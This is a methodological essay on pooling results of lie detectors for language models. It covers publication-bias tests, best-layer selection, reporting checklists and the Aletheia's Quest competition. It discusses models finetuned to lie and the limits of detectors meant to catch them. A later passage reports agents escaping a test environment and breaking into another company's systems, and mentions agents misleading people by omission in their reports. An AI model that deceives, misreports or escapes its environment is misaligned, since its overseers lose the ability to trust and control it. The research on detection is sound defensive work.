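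They also reanalysed five published meta-analyses that had found asymmetry. In three, the asymmetry disappeared once they replaced the standard error with a measure based on sample size. In the largest, which had 1,392 results, trim-and-fill had added 252 imaginary ones and cut the average effect from 0.75 to 0.42. With the sample-size measure, trim-and-fill added none, although Egger's test still found asymmetry.

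The result of Egger's test can depend on the scale used for pooling. In *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026) pooled five measures of how well AI systems recognise risky working postures, each on three scales. Egger's test was significant in 12 of the 15 analyses. For specificity, the share of safe postures that a system classifies correctly, it was significant on two scales but not on the logit scale (p = 0.82).

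### Regression on test-set size

The remedy is to put test-set size on the horizontal axis of the regression. In simulations by Zwetsloot and colleagues, using 1/√n, where n is the sample size, reduced false alarms from 100% to 4%, close to the 5% expected by chance. When they removed most nonsignificant results to imitate publication bias, this version of the test detected the bias 72% of the time.

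Research on diagnostic tests has a version for unequal classes, known as Deeks' test. van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, recommend it over Egger's. It uses the effective sample size,

ESS = 4n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 500 of each, the ESS is 1,000. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, it is only 190. Deeks' test uses an odds ratio as its effect size, but for probes one could fit the same kind of line to AUROCs:

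logit(AUROCᵢ) = a + b/√ESSᵢ + error.

In the example with five tasks, every ESS is 1,000, so the regression has no slope to estimate and can neither detect bias nor raise a false alarm. Many papers use test sets of similar size, and an analyst who pools their results should report that the test is uninformative, not that it found no evidence of bias.

The choice of test can change the conclusion about small-study effects. Van Enst and colleagues applied three tests to 92 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy, and up to 34% of the conclusions differed between tests. They also cite a warning in Cochrane's handbook for such reviews that Deeks' test has little power when accuracy varies between studies, as it usually does.

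A few unusual results can also determine whether a test finds asymmetry. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* applied Deeks' test to 12 studies and got a p-value of 0.022. The asymmetry came mainly from two small studies, one of which had only six patients with the disease and classified everyone correctly. The review reports an unexplained small-study effect rather than publication bias, which seems right. Wang, Luo and Wen (2026) pooled 26 studies in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, and the asymmetry changed direction and significance across their sensitivity analyses.

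### A small-study effect without missing papers

Choosing the best layer can make a funnel plot asymmetric even if every team publishes its paper. In the earlier example of a useless probe, the best of 32 layers with independent errors had an expected AUROC of 0.62 with 50 test examples per class and 0.54 with 500. If many teams reported such scores, a plot of them against test-set size would look the same as if the teams had withheld their failures.

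PET would work well here. The expected excess is the same number of standard errors for any test set size, so the scores fall on a straight line that reaches 0.50 at a standard error of zero. This holds only if every team searches the same number of layers and every task has the same true effect.

Neither condition is realistic. Correlation between the layers' errors shrinks the excess, by two thirds at a correlation of 0.9, and variation between tasks makes the rest harder to detect. Suppose a probe has an average AUROC of 0.80 with a τ of 0.5 on the logit scale, the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and half the tasks have 50 test examples per class and half have 500. Picking the best of 32 layers would then raise scores from the small test sets by 0.02 more than scores from the large ones. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 300 tasks of each size.

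The problem is easier to avoid during data collection, by recording every layer and method that a paper reports. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret's main analysis of accuracy included 241 results, with a pooled value of 89.5% on the logit scale. When they kept only the best algorithm from each study, 18 results remained and the pooled value rose to 97.3%. Part of the increase may come from the change in weights, since studies that tested many algorithms no longer count for more.

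When a paper reports only its best layer, the analyst can partly correct for the selection. In a 32-layer model, if all layers were equally good and their errors independent, a reported AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a true value of about 0.77 with 500 examples per class, but about 0.69 with 50. Correlated errors would make the correction smaller.

### How much selection would overturn a conclusion

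Some statisticians advise against presenting a single corrected average because the corrections rely on assumptions that nobody can check. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes McShane and colleagues' argument that selection models should be used for sensitivity analysis, to show how the result changes with the form and strength of the bias. The analyst can then work out how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

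Methods for assessing how publication bias affects pooled results already exist for diagnostic tests. *A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (2024) fixes the share of studies that are published and recalculates the result under an assumed selection rule. *Nonparametric worst-case bounds for publication bias* (2024) calculates how far the area under a pooled ROC curve could shift under minimal assumptions, without specifying a selection rule.

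A rough version for probes needs only the normal distribution. Suppose that many published results have an average AUROC of 0.80, with a τ of 0.5 on the logit scale and negligible sampling error. Suppose also that researchers published a share p of all their results and withheld exactly the lowest ones. The published average then exceeds the true average by

τ × φ(z) / p,

where τ is the true spread, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the cut-off in standard deviations from the true average. When p is 70%, φ(z)/p is 0.50. The published results also have only 0.70 times the true spread, so the true τ is 0.5/0.70, or 0.71. The published average is therefore too high by 0.35 logits, and the true average AUROC is 0.74.

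| Share of results published | True average AUROC | Lower 95% limit for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The claim that the probe averages above 0.70 is fairly robust, since about 43% of all results would have to be missing to overturn it. The claim that the probe will almost always beat chance on a new task would fail with only 15% missing. (Limits far below 0.50 are an artefact of the symmetric curve, as they were for the ten datasets on Llama.)

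We can't tell from the published results how many others exist, so we have to judge whether 15% or 43% is plausible. As one benchmark, Van Aert and colleagues report that researchers in the social science programme mentioned earlier never wrote up 65% of the studies whose results mostly failed to support the hypothesis, compared with 4% of those whose results mostly supported it. If the same rates held for probes and a third of all attempts failed, about a quarter of the results would be missing. In the worst case, the average AUROC would then be 0.75 and the lower limit for a new task 0.44.

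## What papers should report so that evidence accumulates

Every correction for selective publication needs inputs such as standard errors, the number of test examples and a list of the results each team obtained. Papers on language models often leave these out, and no statistical method can recover them.

### Details missing from published papers

In their review of research on syntax, Graichen and colleagues often found incomplete model names and only partial descriptions of the training and the method, and they could rarely search for the missing details elsewhere. Even for the single benchmark they resorted to, only 11 of 25 papers gave scores for separate grammatical phenomena, and some of those were incomplete.

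The review recommends that papers name the exact version of every model and include technical details even when these are available elsewhere, because models and their documentation often disappear. Papers should also describe their prompts, since a model that seems to fail a test may pass once the prompt includes a few examples. Scores for each category can go in an appendix. The review also recommends that researchers agree on definitions of the phenomena they study, but it describes the current variety of test materials as healthy.

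Papers on probes should report a score for each combination of model and dataset. Mallen and colleagues tabulate transfer results for seven methods and 11 datasets, but they average each one over the eight base models, which reduces 616 results to 77. An analyst can use these averages to estimate variation between datasets but not between models. The table's caption also gives the number of models as 12, although the text lists eight.

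### Stating the target, the uncertainty and the scope

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow that covers the claim itself as well as the experimental details. A paper should define its task by stating the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure. It should report the best explanation's error, because if that is large, no admissible explanation fits well. It should also report whether other explanations fit equally well. For example, if several directions in the activations separate lies from honest replies about equally well, the evidence doesn't establish any one of them as the model's "deception direction".

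A paper should report uncertainty, either by giving intervals or by showing how the result changes with the seed, dataset, checkpoint and analysis. It should also include a null comparison, which applies the same method where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights or a dataset with shuffled labels. It should state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternative explanations remain open.

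Several of these null comparisons need one pass through the network or less. Twenty random draws are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value with B draws is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 draws. But the comparison has to suit the claim. For example, one suggested null randomly rotates the activations at a layer. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so a difference-in-means probe refitted to the rotated activations would get exactly the same score. This null therefore can't test whether truth is linearly decodable, though it could test a claim about individual neurons.

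The same paper calls for meta-analysis in interpretability, supported by standard effect sizes, preregistration and open sharing of activations and outputs. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Johnston and colleagues describe their own experiments as exploratory, and many first tests of a detector would qualify. Exempting such work from null comparisons seems reasonable, but exploratory papers can still list their models and test counts, which meta-analysts need from them as much as from other papers.

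### Preregistered tests that failed

Researchers preregister a study by writing down their hypotheses and analysis before they see the results. Al Zami and colleagues did this for part of their work on the lie detector built from role-played characters. They had added ten characters to an earlier set, and the average AUROC on five datasets rose by 0.101.

Before scoring, they specified six comparisons between their detector and detectors built from randomly chosen characters. Their detector passed four and failed two. One of the failed comparisons tested the rise of 0.101. When they added random characters to random sets, about one set in six gained at least as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the characters they chose. Without this comparison, they could have presented the gain as evidence for the new characters.

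The team also recorded where they departed from their plans. In one case, they replaced a planned null comparison because it turned out to be uninformative. Reporting the change lets readers discount the result.

Preregistration also helps meta-analysis because a public list of planned tests lets the analyst count the ones that nobody reported. The analyst should register a plan too, including the eligibility rule, the effect size and the one or two moderators to be tested.

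### What carries over from existing guidelines

Medicine has had reporting checklists for decades. STARD covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI covers studies of clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. PRISMA-DTA is for systematic reviews of diagnostic tests, so the meta-analyst would use it, not the team that trains a probe. REFORMS covers scientific research that uses machine learning, with particular emphasis on leakage, where information from the test data gets into training.

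Much of STARD applies to probe papers. Its checklist covers how researchers selected patients, how they established the true diagnosis, whether they fixed the threshold in advance and how precise their estimates are. For a lie detector, the true diagnosis corresponds to the label "lie" or "honest", which is often the weakest part of the study. Researchers who follow STARD also include a diagram that accounts for every patient who dropped out. A probe paper could account for dropped datasets and models in the same way.

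Other items on the medical checklists have no obvious use for probes, such as harm to patients from the test itself. The checklists also have no item for the layer or tokens that a probe reads. Nor do they have one for whether training a model to lie worked, which researchers often have to check. Medical studies don't need this check because doctors don't have to cause a disease before testing for it.

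### A minimum record for one result

The record below is for a single result. It combines these recommendations with the information required for a meta-analysis, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard.

| Field | What to record | Analysis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the finetuned checkpoint if there is one | Variation between models |
| Finetuning | Method and data, and whether the model learned the behaviour | Eligibility; moderators |
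| Labels | What counts as a positive example, and who or what decided | Choosing which results to pool |
| Data | Training and test datasets, and prompt templates | Dependence between results; distance from training to test |
| Class counts | Positive and negative test examples | Standard error; tests for small-study effects |
| Detector | Method, and the tokens it reads | Comparison of methods |
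| Layer rule | The layer, and the data used to choose it | Correction for picking the best layer |
| Seeds | Number of runs, and the spread between them | Standard error |
| Baseline | Score of a text-only classifier, and of a null comparison | Gain over a baseline |
| AUROC | At least three decimal places, with its standard error | Pooling; estimating τ |
| Other attempts | Every dataset, model and method tried, with reasons for exclusions | Assessing selective reporting |

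Some of these fields may look minor but can change a result considerably. When Mallen and colleagues compared LoRA with full finetuning, the difference-in-means probe recovered 68% of the performance gap with LoRA and 57% with full finetuning, while CCS recovered 53% and 58%. The choice of finetuning method therefore affects how the two probing methods compare.

The prompt template can matter even more. CCS failed completely on Mistral when the team mixed many templates, but it recovered 52% of the gap when they put the varied texts inside a standard frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. Cooney and colleagues point out that if the model failed to learn the behaviour, both positive and negative detection results are difficult to interpret.

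### Filling in the record

Here is a trial record for one result from Johnston and colleagues. The detector applies the Mahalanobis distance to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the sentiment dataset.

| Field | What the paper gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | An identifier for the finetuned checkpoint |
| Finetuning | All difficulty levels and all names; stopped early using validation loss; the model learned the quirk | Whether the team used LoRA; the strength of the quirk, except in a graph |
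| Labels | Positive if the prompt has a Bob-like name | |
| Data | Trusted: easiest quarter, with four Alice-like names. Test: hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind | The wording of the modified prompts |
| Class counts | | Both counts |
| Detector | Mahalanobis distance on activations between layers | Which tokens it reads |
| Layer rule | Scores for all layers combined and for layer 10 | How the team chose layer 10 |
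| Seeds | | Number of runs and their spread |
| Baseline | | Text-only classifier or null comparison |
| AUROC | 0.541 with all layers combined | Standard error |
| Other attempts | Scores for 11 detectors and ten datasets on this model | Any result for the dataset on capital cities |

The meaning of this result depends on the missing class counts. If the test set had 500 examples in each class, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give a 95% interval from 0.505 to 0.577, so the detector would be slightly better than chance. With 100 in each class, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.62, and the detector might be no better than chance.

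The paper defines its "best" AUROC as the highest from any single layer or from all layers combined, yet the best score it lists for this detector, 0.503 at layer 10, is lower than both the combined score of 0.541 and the average over layers of 0.532. The tables list layer 10 for this detector on all ten datasets. The team may have picked one layer for each detector and kept it throughout, but the paper doesn't explain this. An analyst would do better to use the combined score, which doesn't depend on the choice of a layer.

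The paper also doesn't explain why capital cities are missing from its results. It includes them among the subjects of its datasets and doesn't list them as a finetuning failure. There may well be an innocent reason, which the paper could have given in one sentence.

Mallen and colleagues do better on the points where this record is weak. They used up to 1,000 test examples per dataset, and they specify that a layer's AUROC must exceed 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer scores 0.90 on validation data, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88. Their paper doesn't report the score for each model, but they released their datasets and finetuned models, so someone could recover those scores by rerunning the experiments.

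### Releasing the score of every example

If papers released the detector's score for every test example, along with its label and an identifier, analysts wouldn't need most of the numbers that are now missing. They could calculate any metric, its standard error and the correlation between two detectors on the same questions. They could also correct wrong labels and recalculate the results. Anyone could have checked the Apollo probe's disputed detection rate without running a model if the average score for each reply had been released.

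The score files would be small. The main transfer experiment by Mallen and colleagues produced at most about 672,000 scores, which would take up around five megabytes. Stored activations are much larger, at roughly 260 megabytes for one token from each of 1,000 examples across all layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but they are also more useful because other researchers can train new probes on them.

An analyst who has every score shouldn't necessarily merge the examples into one test set. Suppose a detector separates lies from honest replies perfectly on two datasets of equal size and balance, but all its scores on the first are lower than all its scores on the second. Lies in the first dataset then score below honest replies in the second, so the merged AUROC is only 0.75.

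Merging datasets can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose that 90% of the replies in one dataset are lies, compared with 10% in another of the same size. A detector that scores every reply in the first dataset above every reply in the second, but guesses at random within each, has a merged AUROC of 0.90 even though it only distinguishes the datasets. It is safer to calculate an AUROC for each dataset and then pool these values with a random-effects model.

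### Shared benchmarks and Aletheia's Quest

The case for better reporting is weaker for models with public weights, because anyone can rerun the experiments. One team could run every detector on every dataset, with the same layer rule and the same questions, and publish all the failures. The results would be better evidence than averages collected from papers that used different methods. They would still need a meta-analysis to estimate τ, account for shared models and predict the result on the next task.

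Lie detection came close to having such a grid in the summer of 2026. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) announced a competition in which teams would build detectors for models that lie in different ways. Nine independent groups made the datasets, so competitors could not choose ones that suited their methods. The competition ranked detectors by average AUROC over held-out datasets, and the rules made all submissions public.

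EleutherAI, a research group that entered a team in the competition, later published an account of it. During the competition, teams could test their detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, each with models from three families. Here are the average AUROCs over the three families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
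| Organisers' best baseline probe | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| EleutherAI's final detector, without model internals | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EleutherAI's final detector, with model internals | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The organisers' judge had nearly solved one dataset, Iris, before the competition began and was close to guessing on the other. With only two datasets, the leaderboard gave little indication of how a submission would do on a third. EleutherAI found that submissions whose scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception, so it assembled and released 28 test sets of its own, with 6,168 examples. After three weeks, the organisers also changed the ranking metric from balanced accuracy to AUROC. The judge's balanced accuracy on Iris was only 0.82, so Iris looked much less solved on that metric than on AUROC.

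The final ranking used ten other datasets. Al Zami and colleagues scored their own detector on eight of these under a protocol they had fixed in advance. They could not run it on the other two, partly because access to the finetuned models was restricted. Since scores for each dataset were available, they could recalculate the averages of the 30 published entries over the same eight datasets. Their detector averaged 0.657, which would have put it 16th. When it also read the models' reasoning, it averaged 0.758 and would have come seventh, a difference of nine places from a change that a paper would record in a field as minor as "tokens read".

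Even a shared benchmark can have gaps in its records. Al Zami and colleagues could not determine whether the official runs with access to model internals had applied the finetuned weights to the Qwen models. If they had not, those detectors were tested on activations from a model that had not been trained to lie in that way.

### Keeping a benchmark up to date

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes a benchmark of simulations for testing statistical methods that keeps growing instead of ending like a competition. Anyone who invents a method runs it on the existing tests, and anyone who designs a new test runs the existing methods on it. These rules remove the temptation to design a test that favours one's own method. Contributors also add their raw results to a public store, so nobody has to repeat old calculations.

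Their prototype compares corrections for publication bias. Because it stores raw results, the team could add new performance measures. One of these showed that, for almost every correction, a statistically significant average is nearly as likely when there is no effect as when there is one. RoBMA was the only exception. (Bartoš helped to develop RoBMA, which is the sort of overlap that the proposal is meant to make less important.)

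Bartoš and colleagues warn that redundant tests can distort a leaderboard. Suppose detector A scores 0.95 on arithmetic and 0.60 on each of three kinds of lie, while detector B scores 0.70 on all four. B has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.69. If someone adds four more arithmetic datasets with similar scores, A's average rises to 0.82 and A ranks first, although neither detector has changed. A multilevel model that groups related datasets would largely prevent this, which is another reason to apply meta-analysis to a benchmark's results.

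### Models and tasks that a rerun would miss

Outsiders can't rerun a probe on a model whose internals they can't see. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) explain that companies resist giving this access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. They report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

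If investigators get little access to a company's models even after a serious incident, researchers can hardly expect to repeat every probing experiment on them. The company's published numbers may be the only evidence, so a complete record matters more than it would for an open model. The same is true of older models that are no longer available.

Partial access might help. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open models and found that the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial, while deeper access added little. A company could perhaps share that layer alone. But more access did not always improve detection of kinds of lie absent from the training data, and Mallen and colleagues found that probes on late layers sometimes follow the model's output when that output is wrong. Alternatively, the company could run public detectors itself and release the score of every example,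 which would reveal far less than activations or weights. Bartoš and colleagues suggest something similar for commercial statistical software, where licence holders could add the missing results later.

Limited compute is another obstacle. Cooney and colleagues tested models with up to a trillion parameters, and few academic groups could repeat that for every new detector. *Aletheia's Quest* gave each detector 30 minutes per dataset of 400 examples, which kept the competition's compute manageable but ruled out slower methods. Bartoš and colleagues suggest running compute-heavy methods on a random part of the benchmark. The result is less precise, but a random-effects analysis can use it if the paper reports its standard error.

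The choice of tasks is the hardest limitation to remove. *Aletheia's Quest* used the definition of lying from Liars' Bench, under which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. EleutherAI's team points out that an agent on a long task might instead deceive people by leaving things out or distorting its report, without making any clearly false statement. Such behaviour is harder to label, and current benchmarks mostly leave it out. The spread of scores on the ten datasets can't show how well any detector would detect a misleading omission, however many detectors compete. That evidence has to come from other teams using other definitions, and a later analyst can combine it with the rest only if their papers record what they counted as deception.
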